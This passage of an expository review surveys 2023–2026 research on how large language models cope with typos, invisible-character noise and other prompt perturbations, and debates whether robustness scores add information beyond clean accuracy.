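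A larger test set therefore makes the same network look more robust, so the values of θ for 31 countries and for 1,000 digits are not strictly comparable. θ also doesn't limit the error on any single input. If θ is 0.052, the average error over 10,000 inputs will rarely exceed 0.052, but the network can still be badly wrong on several hundred of them. To check for bad individual results, a tester can use the 95th percentile of the errors on single inputs, which doesn't shrink as the test set grows, or the share of inputs that meet Robey and colleagues' condition.

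## How large language models handle misspelled text, 2023 to 2026

Language models receive text as tokens instead of letters. A typo such as "porblem", which a person sees as the right letters slightly out of order, can replace one familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. Researchers have been studying how models handle this, and whether wrong answers come from the unfamiliar tokens or from information that the typo destroyed.

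### From letters to tokens

Most developers make a list of tokens by running a program that starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text. It might join "t" and "h" early on, and later "th" and "e". The program stops when the list reaches a chosen size. The open models tested in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) have lists of about 33,000 to 256,000 tokens.

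Most models have a single token for "problem" because the word is common, but they split the misspelling "porblem" into several tokens, which might be "por", "ble" and "m", depending on the model. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, learned in training, that reflects how the token is used. The numbers for "por" and "ble" were learned mostly from other words, so the model has to infer "problem" from the combination of tokens and the context.

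Large language models can handle misspelled text surprisingly well. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could restore sentences almost perfectly even when the letters in each word were in random order. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result showed that a model can recover the spelling even though it reads text as tokens.

### Broken tokens and added noise

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, to separate the effect of broken tokens from the effect of altered text.

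They first left the text unchanged but gave the model every character as a separate token:

| Model | Correct with normal tokens | Correct with one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

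The larger models' performance fell only slightly, although they rarely encounter text in this form. They answered without commenting on the unusual tokens or first trying to put the words back together. Performance fell far more in the smallest models, so the ability to read text letter by letter seems to come with size.

Zhuo and colleagues then added noise using 256 invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. These characters normally adjust how the preceding symbol looks. The researchers inserted one at random after every character of the problem, including spaces, so "the" became six tokens. They designed the method to deter cheating in online exams. The question looks normal to a candidate, but a candidate who pastes it into a chatbot also pastes the noise.

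Qwen3-30B can answer directly or in a "thinking" mode, in which it first writes out its reasoning at length. The noise lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 43.4% without thinking and from 95.6% to 57.5% with it. Without thinking, splitting the clean text lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points, compared with 50.7 points for splitting and noise together. For Llama 3.1 70B, the losses were 5.3 and 83.6 points. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the added characters, not from the loss of familiar tokens. Models also differed widely. DeepSeek-Reasoner still got 88.5% right with one invisible character after each visible one, and 70.6% with three.

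Regular noise reduced accuracy less than irregular noise. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 25.8% when the number of inserted characters varied randomly between zero and two instead of staying fixed at one, even though the average was the same.

Tokens that combine real text with noise can do even more damage. When Zhuo and colleagues instead inserted a visible "A" after each character, accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two As. The tokenizer had merged many of the single As with neighbouring letters. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, accuracy was no longer lower with one A than with two. An ordinary typo can have a similar effect, because the pieces of a misspelled word may be tokens with their own meanings. This may be one reason typos made results vary more than new splits did in the retokenization study described earlier.

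Unlike ordinary typos, the noise in these tests affects every character but leaves all the original letters in place and in order. A perfect reader could recover the whole problem, so the entire drop in performance is due to the model.

### Cleaning the text before answering

A person given such a text might copy out the clean version first. Qwen3-30B often did the same without being told to. Zhuo and colleagues sorted its replies without thinking, using the same model to help with the classification:

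| What the model wrote before its answer | Share of replies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean copy of the problem | 22.4% | 93% |
| A clean copy with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| No clean copy | 32.7% | 33% |

The model almost always answered correctly when it copied the problem accurately, but it did no better with a faulty copy than with no copy. This doesn't prove that copying helps, since the model may find some problems easier both to copy and to solve. Changing the prompt gives better evidence. In thinking mode, telling the model to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem raised accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%. Without thinking, the same instruction raised it from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. (The paper's text attributes the 78.8% to thinking mode, but its results table lists it under non-thinking.) Llama 3.1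 70B's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example.

To produce a clean copy, the model must already have made some sense of the noisy text. It could follow a rule, such as skipping every second token and copying the rest. Zhuo and colleagues instead propose implicit denoising, in which the model gradually gives more weight to the real characters as the text passes through its layers and recovers the meaning before it writes anything.

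The model wrote "the" as a single token, not as "t", "h" and "e", even when the worked example had one token per character. Some of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, focused mainly on the visible characters. In most layers, the internal representations of clean and noisy versions of the text had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

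The length of the text mattered too. Zhuo and colleagues put uninformative background sentences in front of each problem. In tests without thinking, the longest introduction lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 93.2% on clean text and from 43.4% to 5.2% on noisy text. They take this as evidence against a rule for skipping characters, because such a rule should work equally well on long and short texts.

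The hypothesis is plausible, but none of these observations settles it. Models usually write common words as single tokens, regardless of how they identified the word. The similarity score is hard to interpret without a comparison between unrelated texts, which can also have similar representations. Even a model that follows a rule might lose track of its position more often in a long text. The evidence does suggest that the process, whatever it is, is fragile, because the representations of the clean and noisy versions of one problem grew less alike as the model processed more noisy words.

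### Following a typo through the layers

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of six kinds of noise on four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and two small Qwen2.5 models. The study used 300 Wikipedia passages and measured both the models' output and their activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

One output measure was how much the model's continuation of the text changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different one. The other was surprise, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. On clean text, the smallest GPT-2 had an average surprise of 3.9. With noise, it had these results:

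| Noise | Rate applies to | Change in continuation at 5% | At 30% | Surprise at 5% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | characters | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Random words | words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | words | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

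A 5% chance of a keyboard typo in each character damages 23% of five-letter words, so it is fairer to compare typos at 5% with random words at 30%. In that comparison, typos do slightly less harm than random words, although they look much more harmful when both rates are 5%. At 30%, random tokens change the continuation less than typos do but cause more surprise.

Chan and colleagues compared activations using centered kernel alignment, a score that is close to 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. Typos and random characters had the lowest scores. However, the method compares the clean and noisy texts position by position, so if a typo adds one token, every later word shifts by one position and is compared with the wrong word. The low scores therefore don't show that typos and random characters disturb the layers most. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which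 doesn't affect random or shuffled tokens.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) instead measures how a typo's effect changes with distance from the typo. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typo turned the activations about ten tokens later by less than 15% of the angle it turned them at its own position, and two other models had a similar pattern. A keyboard slip ten tokens before the end of a prompt turned the activations at the end by 4.7 degrees, while the activations for two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart. Replacing the question mark just before the end with a slash turned the activations at the end by 26.4 degrees, and replacing it with a full stop turned them by 7.9 degrees.

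Position accounts for some of that difference, since the punctuation was much closer to the point of measurement. Even so, the rapid decline may explain why many typos don't change the answer. It also suggests that a typo matters more when it damages information that the answer depends on and that appears nowhere else in the text.

### Attention and altered numbers

Zhu and colleagues studied how typos affect attention in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They made one typo in each affected word, either substituting a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they added filler such as "um" and "you know", which lengthens the text without damaging any words. They tested the models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems).

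When 10% of words had typos, Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard slips and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding filler left the score at 84.0%, so the longer text did not cause the drop. The models gave the misspelled words a large share of their attention, up to 53% in Qwen3.5-9B when 30% of the words had swapped letters.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a typo damages the content and the attention together, so repairing one isn't enough. They ran four models on questions with typos and restored parts of the computation from the clean versions. Restoring only the attention pattern made three of the four models significantly worse. Restoring only the numbers that represent the clean tokens clearly helped just one model. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models and made no clear difference in the fourth. With 100 questions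 per model, the estimates are imprecise. The 71%, for Llama 3.1 8B, has a confidence interval from 41% to 103%.

A larger difficulty is that the typos could also hit numbers and so change the right answer. Restoring the clean tokens then also restores the original number. In Zhu and colleagues' data, among GSM8K problems that the models had solved without typos, swaps led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases when they hit a number and 33% when they didn't. Once the researchers accounted for whether a swap hit a number, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the amount of diverted attention predicted failure. The GSM8K losses therefore include both questions the models misread and questions whose right answers had changed.

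The paper also argues that broken tokens are the main cause of failure, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. In a controlled test on 500 problems, keyboard typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 69.4% to 64.2%, and neutral padding of the same length lowered it to 66.2%. The ten-problem difference between typos and padding could be chance. Across 4,160 answers, more fragmentation went with more failures, but the noise rate in those tests ranged from 5% to 30%, so fragmentation may partly reflect the number of typos.

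The sizes of the losses also require caution because they can differ widely between tests. With swaps in a nominal 10% of words, Llama 3.1 8B lost 27.8 points on GSM8K in the main test but only 1.2 points in the controlled test.

### Twelve models and three kinds of typo

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) examine more broadly how much typos reduce accuracy. They tested twelve open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, on multiple-choice questions. They made three noisy versions of each question, with wrong letters, a duplicated letter or a missing letter in the affected words. Each version had errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. They added no errors to the answer options.

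On MMLU, the average losses across the twelve models, calculated from the published scores, were:

| Error | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 1.6 points | 3.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Missing letter | 1.3 points | 3.2 points | 5.4 points |
| Duplicated letter | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

Duplicating a letter does about half as much harm as removing one. Both usually break up the word's familiar token, but only removal loses a letter. This suggests that the harm depends on what information about the word the pieces retain, as well as on how many pieces there are.

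With wrong letters in half the words, Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, 10.6 points, and Gemma 7B lost the least, 3.4 points. Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between size and robustness, and suggest that Phi-3.5-mini lost so much because its training text was unusually clean. Size does seem to help, at least among the Llama models, once scores are adjusted for guessing, which gets 25% of four-option questions right. With the same noise, Llama 3.2 1B lost 26% of its margin over guessing, and the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B lost 17%.

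On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, Gemma 2 2B scored 7.35% on clean questions and 22.17% with wrong letters in 10% of words. Its instruction-trained version went from 9.38% to 28.90%. The clean test probably had a fault, such as answers that the scoring program failed to recognise, because both clean scores are below the 10% that guessing would give on ten options, and typos are very unlikely to triple a model's ability. Kodavali and Singh count these two models as especially robust, but the change in score can't measure robustness without a correct baseline.

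On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose and fell without a pattern. Several models scored close to chance even on clean text, so typos could not lower their scores much.

The MMLU losses are much smaller than those in Zhu and colleagues' tests. With typos in 30% of words, Llama 3.1 8B fell to about 50% on PIQA, no better than guessing between its two options. On MMLU, the same model lost only 4.6 points with wrong letters at the same rate. Kodavali and Singh did not alter the answer options, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe typos in the words of the prompt as a whole. If these included the options, that could explain part of the gap, because PIQA's options contain much of the information. The tasks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

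Typos also harm performance more than many other kinds of careless writing. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) describes tests of 41 models that sorted short requests by purpose. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean text, typos lowered scores the most, and their effect varied the most. Swapping adjacent words lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points, removing punctuation had almost no effect, and putting everything in lower case had no measurable effect. Each score came from 500 requests and a single random draw of the noise.

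### The frontier models of 2026

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, with its reasoning switched off and with reasoning set to high. They used 100 questions per task and put typos in 10% of the words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Reasoning | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | off | 88 | 77 | 87 |
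| BoolQ | high | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | off | 95 | 79 | 88 |
| PIQA | high | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | off | 83 | 77 | 86 |
| HellaSwag | high | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | off | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| GSM8K | high | 96 | 87 | 73 |

On average, keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, perhaps because an early misreading carries through more steps. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The reasoning mode made 23 more errors in 400 questions, which is about the largest difference that chance would normally produce. HellaSwag alone accounts for 14 of the 23, and on PIQA the reasoning mode did better. In mathematics, a model that reasons carefully may also be more likely to solve an altered problem correctly and be marked wrong for it.

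Thinking helped Qwen3-30B handle Zhuo and colleagues' invisible characters. These left every word and number in the text recoverable, so extra reasoning could recover them. Reasoning cannot recover a number that a typo has replaced with another plausible one.

There are few other results for recent commercial models. Lee and Lee found that Korean typos lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Romanou and colleagues measured a loss of roughly 2% for Claude Opus 4.5, far less than Zhu and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published random-typo results for the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is unclear whether their losses are as large as GPT-5.4's, or whether they have any at all.

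### When correction makes things worse

Correcting the text before the model answers didn't work reliably in Zhu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips on BoolQ, or three questions out of 100, but on GSM8K problems with swapped letters it increased the loss by 29%, or about four questions out of 100. A spell-checker can replace a misspelled word with a wrong but real one, so the text no longer shows that there was an error.

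Asking the model itself to repair the text recovered half of the loss from keyboard slips on GSM8K but lowered its BoolQ score from 73% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model rewriting the passage that the question depends on. That can't be the full explanation, because guessing yes or no without reading the passage would score far higher than 13%. Many replies probably contained no usable answer.

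Typos in a prompt can disrupt the format of a model's answer even when the model isn't asked to correct them. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, the prompt asked for only the chosen options, but GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, began several replies with "Likely a typo". A person would find the comment helpful, but a scoring program that expects a letter may mark the reply wrong.

Zhuo and colleagues' instruction to remove the noise worked much better, probably because deleting foreign characters doesn't require guessing what the writer meant. Anyone who adds a correction step should therefore test it on clean text and on several kinds of typo. An average over all inputs could hide a serious failure on one type of question.

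### Medical questions

Typos are likely in medical use, where people may write while ill, tired or in a hurry. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi et al., 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health-related web searches contain a typo. The study tested three models, identified only as GPT, Llama and BlueBERT (an older model trained on medical text). All three judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about patients' notes.

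The researchers altered the text in three ways, each at three levels: typos, words replaced with similar-sounding ones, and missing words. Each task's test set had 1,000 examples. They called a result stable if performance fell by less than 5% of its original value, a decrease if it fell by 5% to 50%, and catastrophic if it fell by more than 50%.

The headline result is that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 scenarios, or 56%. These scenarios are not separate experiments, however. There are only 72 combinations of model, task, type of noise and level, and the study counts each one three or four times, once for every measure of performance. Counting each combination once gives:

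| Noise | Better | Stable | Decrease | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Similar-sounding words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Typos never halved performance, but missing words did in four of 24 cases. Models can often work out what a misspelled word was meant to be but can only guess when a word is missing.

The noise rate for typos is hard to interpret because two passages describe it differently. One gives the levels as 10%, 30% and 50% of all characters. The other describes choosing a percentage of words, only from the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and altering 20% to 50% of the letters in each. The second seems more likely, because altering half of all characters would leave little readable text. "Stable" is also a generous label for medical use, since it includes a model that makes 40% more mistakes when its accuracy falls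 from 90% to 86%.

Some of the improvements are misleading too. In one example, the model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the answer key had it under diseases of the digestive system. When typos altered words such as "cancer" and "carcinoma", the model switched to the expected category. The score improved because the typos hid evidence for a reasonable answer that didn't match the key.

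Accuracy on noisy text counts every mistake equally, but a model that wrongly tells a patient to stay at home may do more harm than one that recommends an unnecessary appointment. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues changed patients' messages in ways that had no clinical meaning, including typos, extra spaces and a different tone. The changes made the models' treatment recommendations less consistent and less accurate, and tended to make the models recommend less care.

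## Whether noise scores add anything to accuracy, 2024 to 2026

A noise test at least doubles the number of model runs, because the tester needs results on both clean and altered inputs. The extra runs are wasted if a model's clean accuracy already predicts how well it handles noise, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

### Separating models that tie on clean text

Many models answer nearly every question on an easy test correctly, so their scores don't show which model is better. William Bradley proposed adding noise to fix this in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, which he revised in May 2025. His "garbling trick" plots a model's score against p, the probability of garbling each character of a passage.

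Bradley drew 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection in which each correct answer is a phrase from a short passage. GPT-4o wrote two wrong options for each question. The program garbled passages by replacing each selected character with a random byte, with all 256 values equally likely. Most of these values aren't letters, so the result looks more like a damaged file than bad typing. When each character has a 30% chance of being selected (p = 30%), only about 17% of five-letter words remain unchanged.

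Models could often answer the questions without the passage. In an early trial, the best model scored about 65% with a completely garbled passage, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. Bradley therefore kept only the 1,027 questions that both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong without the passage.

One test covered 12 models at eight garbling rates between 0 and 90%. Many scores on clean passages were too close to tell apart, but by 30% garbling they had spread out. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, matched much larger models on clean text, but its curve under noise resembled those of the other small models. At 40%, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and OpenAI's o1-preview second. Both reason at length before answering. Two other reasoning models did much worse. DeepSeek-R1 tied with the non-reasoning Qwen2 72B, and o3-mini finished below Llama 3.1 70B.

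Bradley's choice of questions makes the curves hard to interpret at high noise rates. GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the better models up to 50% but fell below the others at 60%. Once a passage is unreadable, a model has to guess, and the test contains only questions on which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had guessed wrong. By 60%, all but the top two models scored well below the 33% expected from chance, probably because language models tend to make the same wrong guesses.

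Bradley's results show that noise can make an exhausted test useful again. But a harder test on clean text might have separated the models in the same way, so the results don't establish that handling noise is a separate ability. The ranking at 40% noise mostly fits general ability, with the smallest models at the bottom. The weak results of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that noise might reveal something beyond general ability, but Bradley didn't compare his ranking with one from a harder clean test. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025) uses a similar design for programming problems, with ten versions of each problem at increasing rates of typos or deleted words.

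### The case that robustness follows from competence

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model becomes robust on a task simply by mastering it. The paper recommends putting less effort into measuring robustness separately, since robustness should improve along with accuracy.

They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six data sets. The models averaged 97% on the easiest, IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and 45% on the hardest, GPQA. Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. (Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.) A model was consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

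Across the 54 pairs of model and data set, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On the fitted line, each additional point of accuracy corresponded to 1.05 more points of consistency.

Only part of this study concerns random noise. Eight of the 24 configurations had no added noise, eight replaced the spaces in the prompt with another character, such as a tab, and eight put 70 random characters at the beginning and end. None contained typos. Both temperatures were above zero, so a model could change its answer even if the prompt stayed the same. The study did not repeat any configuration many times, so it is unclear how many of the inconsistent answers came from changes to the prompt.

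*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports similar evidence for prompts. In its analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with higher average scores were also more stable under changes of style. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since the scores of a prompt that nearly always works can't vary much.

### The random baseline

High accuracy makes some consistency inevitable, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline. If each answer is independently right with probability a, the model's accuracy, then the model gets all 24 versions of a question right with probability a^24, or about 38% at 96% accuracy. On IMDB, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, but the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that the models are much more robust than high accuracy alone would make them.

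The baseline is too low because it is calculated as if every question were equally difficult. A model could instead always get 95% of the questions right and get the 5% that are hard right one time in five. Its accuracy would again be 96%, but it would be consistent on about 95% of the questions. It would be this consistent because it knows most of the answers, not because it is unusually robust.

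Differences in difficulty between questions always push consistency above the baseline. If q(x) is the chance of a right answer to question x, and the 24 answers are independent given the question, then the model gets all 24 right on a share of questions equal to the average of q(x)^24. This can't be lower than the baseline, which is the 24th power of the average q(x). Consistency above the baseline therefore shows only that some questions are easier than others, and isn't evidence for or against the claim that robustness follows from competence.

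### Between tasks and within one task

The 92.4% figure is better evidence, but it combines very different tasks. If models are accurate and consistent on film reviews, and inaccurate and inconsistent on graduate science questions, the correlation will be high even if accuracy predicts little about consistency within either task. A developer choosing between two models for one task needs to know how they differ on that task.

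In the study, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, yet the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The fitted line predicts a difference of about one point. Even with only 100 questions, a 22-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that models can differ in this way but consider such differences modest compared with the overall trend.

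Their second source of evidence is ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR defines robustness as one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on the same question. Across its data sets, they report a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness. In the published scores of 14 models, the correlation is 0.98 on one of those data sets, WikiTableQuestions, where most models score above 80%, but −0.11 on another, FinQA, which has harder questions about financial reports.

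Llama 3.1 8B causes most of the difference. It scored 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness of all 14 models, at 0.63, because a model that is nearly always wrong has little room to vary. Without it, the correlation on FinQA rises to 0.61. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide to robustness on tasks that models do fairly well, but a poor one on tasks they mostly fail.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report that each setting had only a minor effect on average performance. The noise setting explained at most 0.5% of the variance in individual scores. Individual scores vary a great deal because each is either right or wrong, so even a small share of their variance can mean a noticeable difference in accuracy. On RewardBench, where the models averaged 73% and the effect was largest, 0.5% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about three points in accuracy between noise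 settings, which is as large as many of the typo effects described in earlier sections.

Knowing a model's size does not replace testing its robustness. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares each model's best and worst scores across several versions of the prompt. For ten models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters, the gap on a film-review test did not shrink with size. The rank correlation between size and gap was 0.26, but with only ten models this could easily be chance.

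### Variance between questions and between prompts

Romanou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Brittlebench* (March 2026, revised October 2026), arguing that robustness is a separate property that average performance doesn't reveal. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the prompts in four ways: changing words (including typos, missing common words and extra spaces), padding the prompt with extra characters, adding a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrasing.

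Their main measure divides the variance of a model's right-or-wrong scores into two parts. These are the V and S from the earlier discussion of sample size, with all the prompt changes in place of a single kind of noise:

total variance = V + S

brittleness score = S / (V + S)

V comes from differences between questions, and S from differences between versions of the same question. Take a test with four questions:

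| Question | q(x) | Squared distance from the average q(x) | q(x) × (1 − q(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | V = 0.125 | S = 0.125 |

The total variance is 0.25, and half of it comes from the prompt, so the brittleness score is 50%. Most of the open models scored roughly 50%, and the commercial models scored above 25%.

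A model can have a high brittleness score even if only a few questions are unstable. The total variance equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, and a few unstable questions can then make up most of it. A model that guesses at random among four options also has a brittleness score of 100%, because its q(x) is 0.25 for every question and V is therefore zero.

Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. One explanation they suggest is that many models have reached similar competence on these tests, so they differ mainly in robustness. This is plausible for MMLU, but guessing is a more likely explanation for GPQA, where seven of the nine open models in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study scored below 50%.

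The score may also include variation unrelated to the prompt. The calculation assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the single runs mentioned earlier can't show whether it does. If a model answers an identical prompt correctly half the time, that question adds 0.25 to the sum behind S even though the prompt had no effect. The brittleness score is therefore an upper limit on the prompt's share. It also depends on which prompt changes are used, because harsher ones would raise S.

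### How much accuracy the models lost

The most harmful change to words was runs of extra spaces for Claude Opus 4.5 and typos for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Averaged over the six benchmarks, extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.49 points, and typos lowered GPT-5's by 9.32 points. Typos lowered Claude's accuracy by only 4.28 points.

The largest drop can differ substantially from the average. Padding with quotation marks caused Claude's largest drop from padding, 1.87 points. Padding with spaces or new lines raised its score, so the average effect of padding was a gain of 0.2 points.

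The table shows the largest drops, in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals are wide because they reflect differences between only six benchmarks:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Changes to words | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 (3.2 to 15.6) | 5.4 (4.3 to 7.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 (3.5 to 17.5) | 16.5 (10.4 to 24.4) |
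| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 (5.0 to 17.5) | 7.2 (4.5 to 10.8) |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 (5.4 to 15.2) | 6.7 (2.6 to 13.1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 (4.2 to 15.5) | 10.5 (5.6 to 16.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 (5.0 to 17.2) | 21.6 (15.1 to 28.5) |

The padding results are the best evidence that robustness doesn't simply follow from accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B were almost equally accurate on clean prompts, but Qwen3-8B lost about nine times as many points when prompts were padded, and the intervals don't overlap. However, padding adds the same five characters to the beginning and end of every prompt, so it isn't random noise.

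The evidence is much weaker for changes to words, which include the random typos. All eight drops are between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and their intervals all overlap one another. Clean accuracy explains only about 11% of the variation in these drops, but most of that variation may be due to chance.

The result also depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of a model's margin over guessing. Assuming that guessing gets about 25% of the questions right, changes to words removed 12% of Claude's margin and 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The weakest model lost about as many points as GPT-5 but a far larger share of its margin on clean text, which is closer to what the competence argument predicts.

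### Typo rates and altered questions

Brittlebench's typos are much denser than most people's. By default, each word has a 50% chance of typos and each character has a 50% chance. The highest human rate in the spelling research described earlier was 10 to 15% of words, for web queries. GPT-5's drop of 9.32 points therefore measures the effect of badly damaged text, not how much accuracy it would lose with ordinary users.

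Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of changes for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. Padding with more spaces or new lines made little consistent difference, while large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops. Combining changes could lower accuracy far more. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the changes affected the result.

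GPT-5, this time with medium reasoning, checked 2,400 altered questions, each with one of the four riskiest changes (typos, missing common words, merged words and split words). It flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer, which gives the 99.8% mentioned earlier.

But GPT-5 agreed with the human experts in only 94% of cases. If it also rejected almost no questions in the shared sample, most of the disagreements must be over questions that only the experts considered damaged. The true share of damaged questions could then be nearer 6% than 0.2%, enough to explain part of the drop in accuracy. The judges also saw the original next to the altered version, which made damaged text easier for them to read than for the models taking the test.

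Some losses come from errors in the form of the answer rather than from misreading the problem. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changes to words reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model sometimes copied split words from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the program wouldn't run. A developer would still want to know about this failure, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the problem.

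### Reasoning and robustness

If robustness follows from competence, a method that makes a model more accurate should also make it more robust. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning before answering. Across about 84,000 questions, reasoning raised accuracy on clean prompts from 92.0% to 93.0%. Typos, missing common words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by an average of 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it. The effect is in the predicted direction but small. It is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, which found a larger loss with reasoning but used only 400 questions.

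Claude's clean accuracy without reasoning was 92.0% in the reasoning comparison but 78.6% in the main results. The comparison left out questions if the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from one of the replies. If these exclusions explain much of the gap, answer format may also have affected the main results.

GPT-5 also rated the quality of Claude's written reasoning from 0 to 100. The changes lowered the average rating by about two points, and correct answers tended to have higher ratings. This is consistent with the idea that misreading a prompt sometimes harms the reasoning that was supposed to correct for the misreading.

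### Changes in ranking

A uniform drop in accuracy across models would make no difference to someone choosing between them. But Romanou and colleagues report that the ranking of the six open models shifted in 63% of cases, where a case is one change applied to one benchmark.

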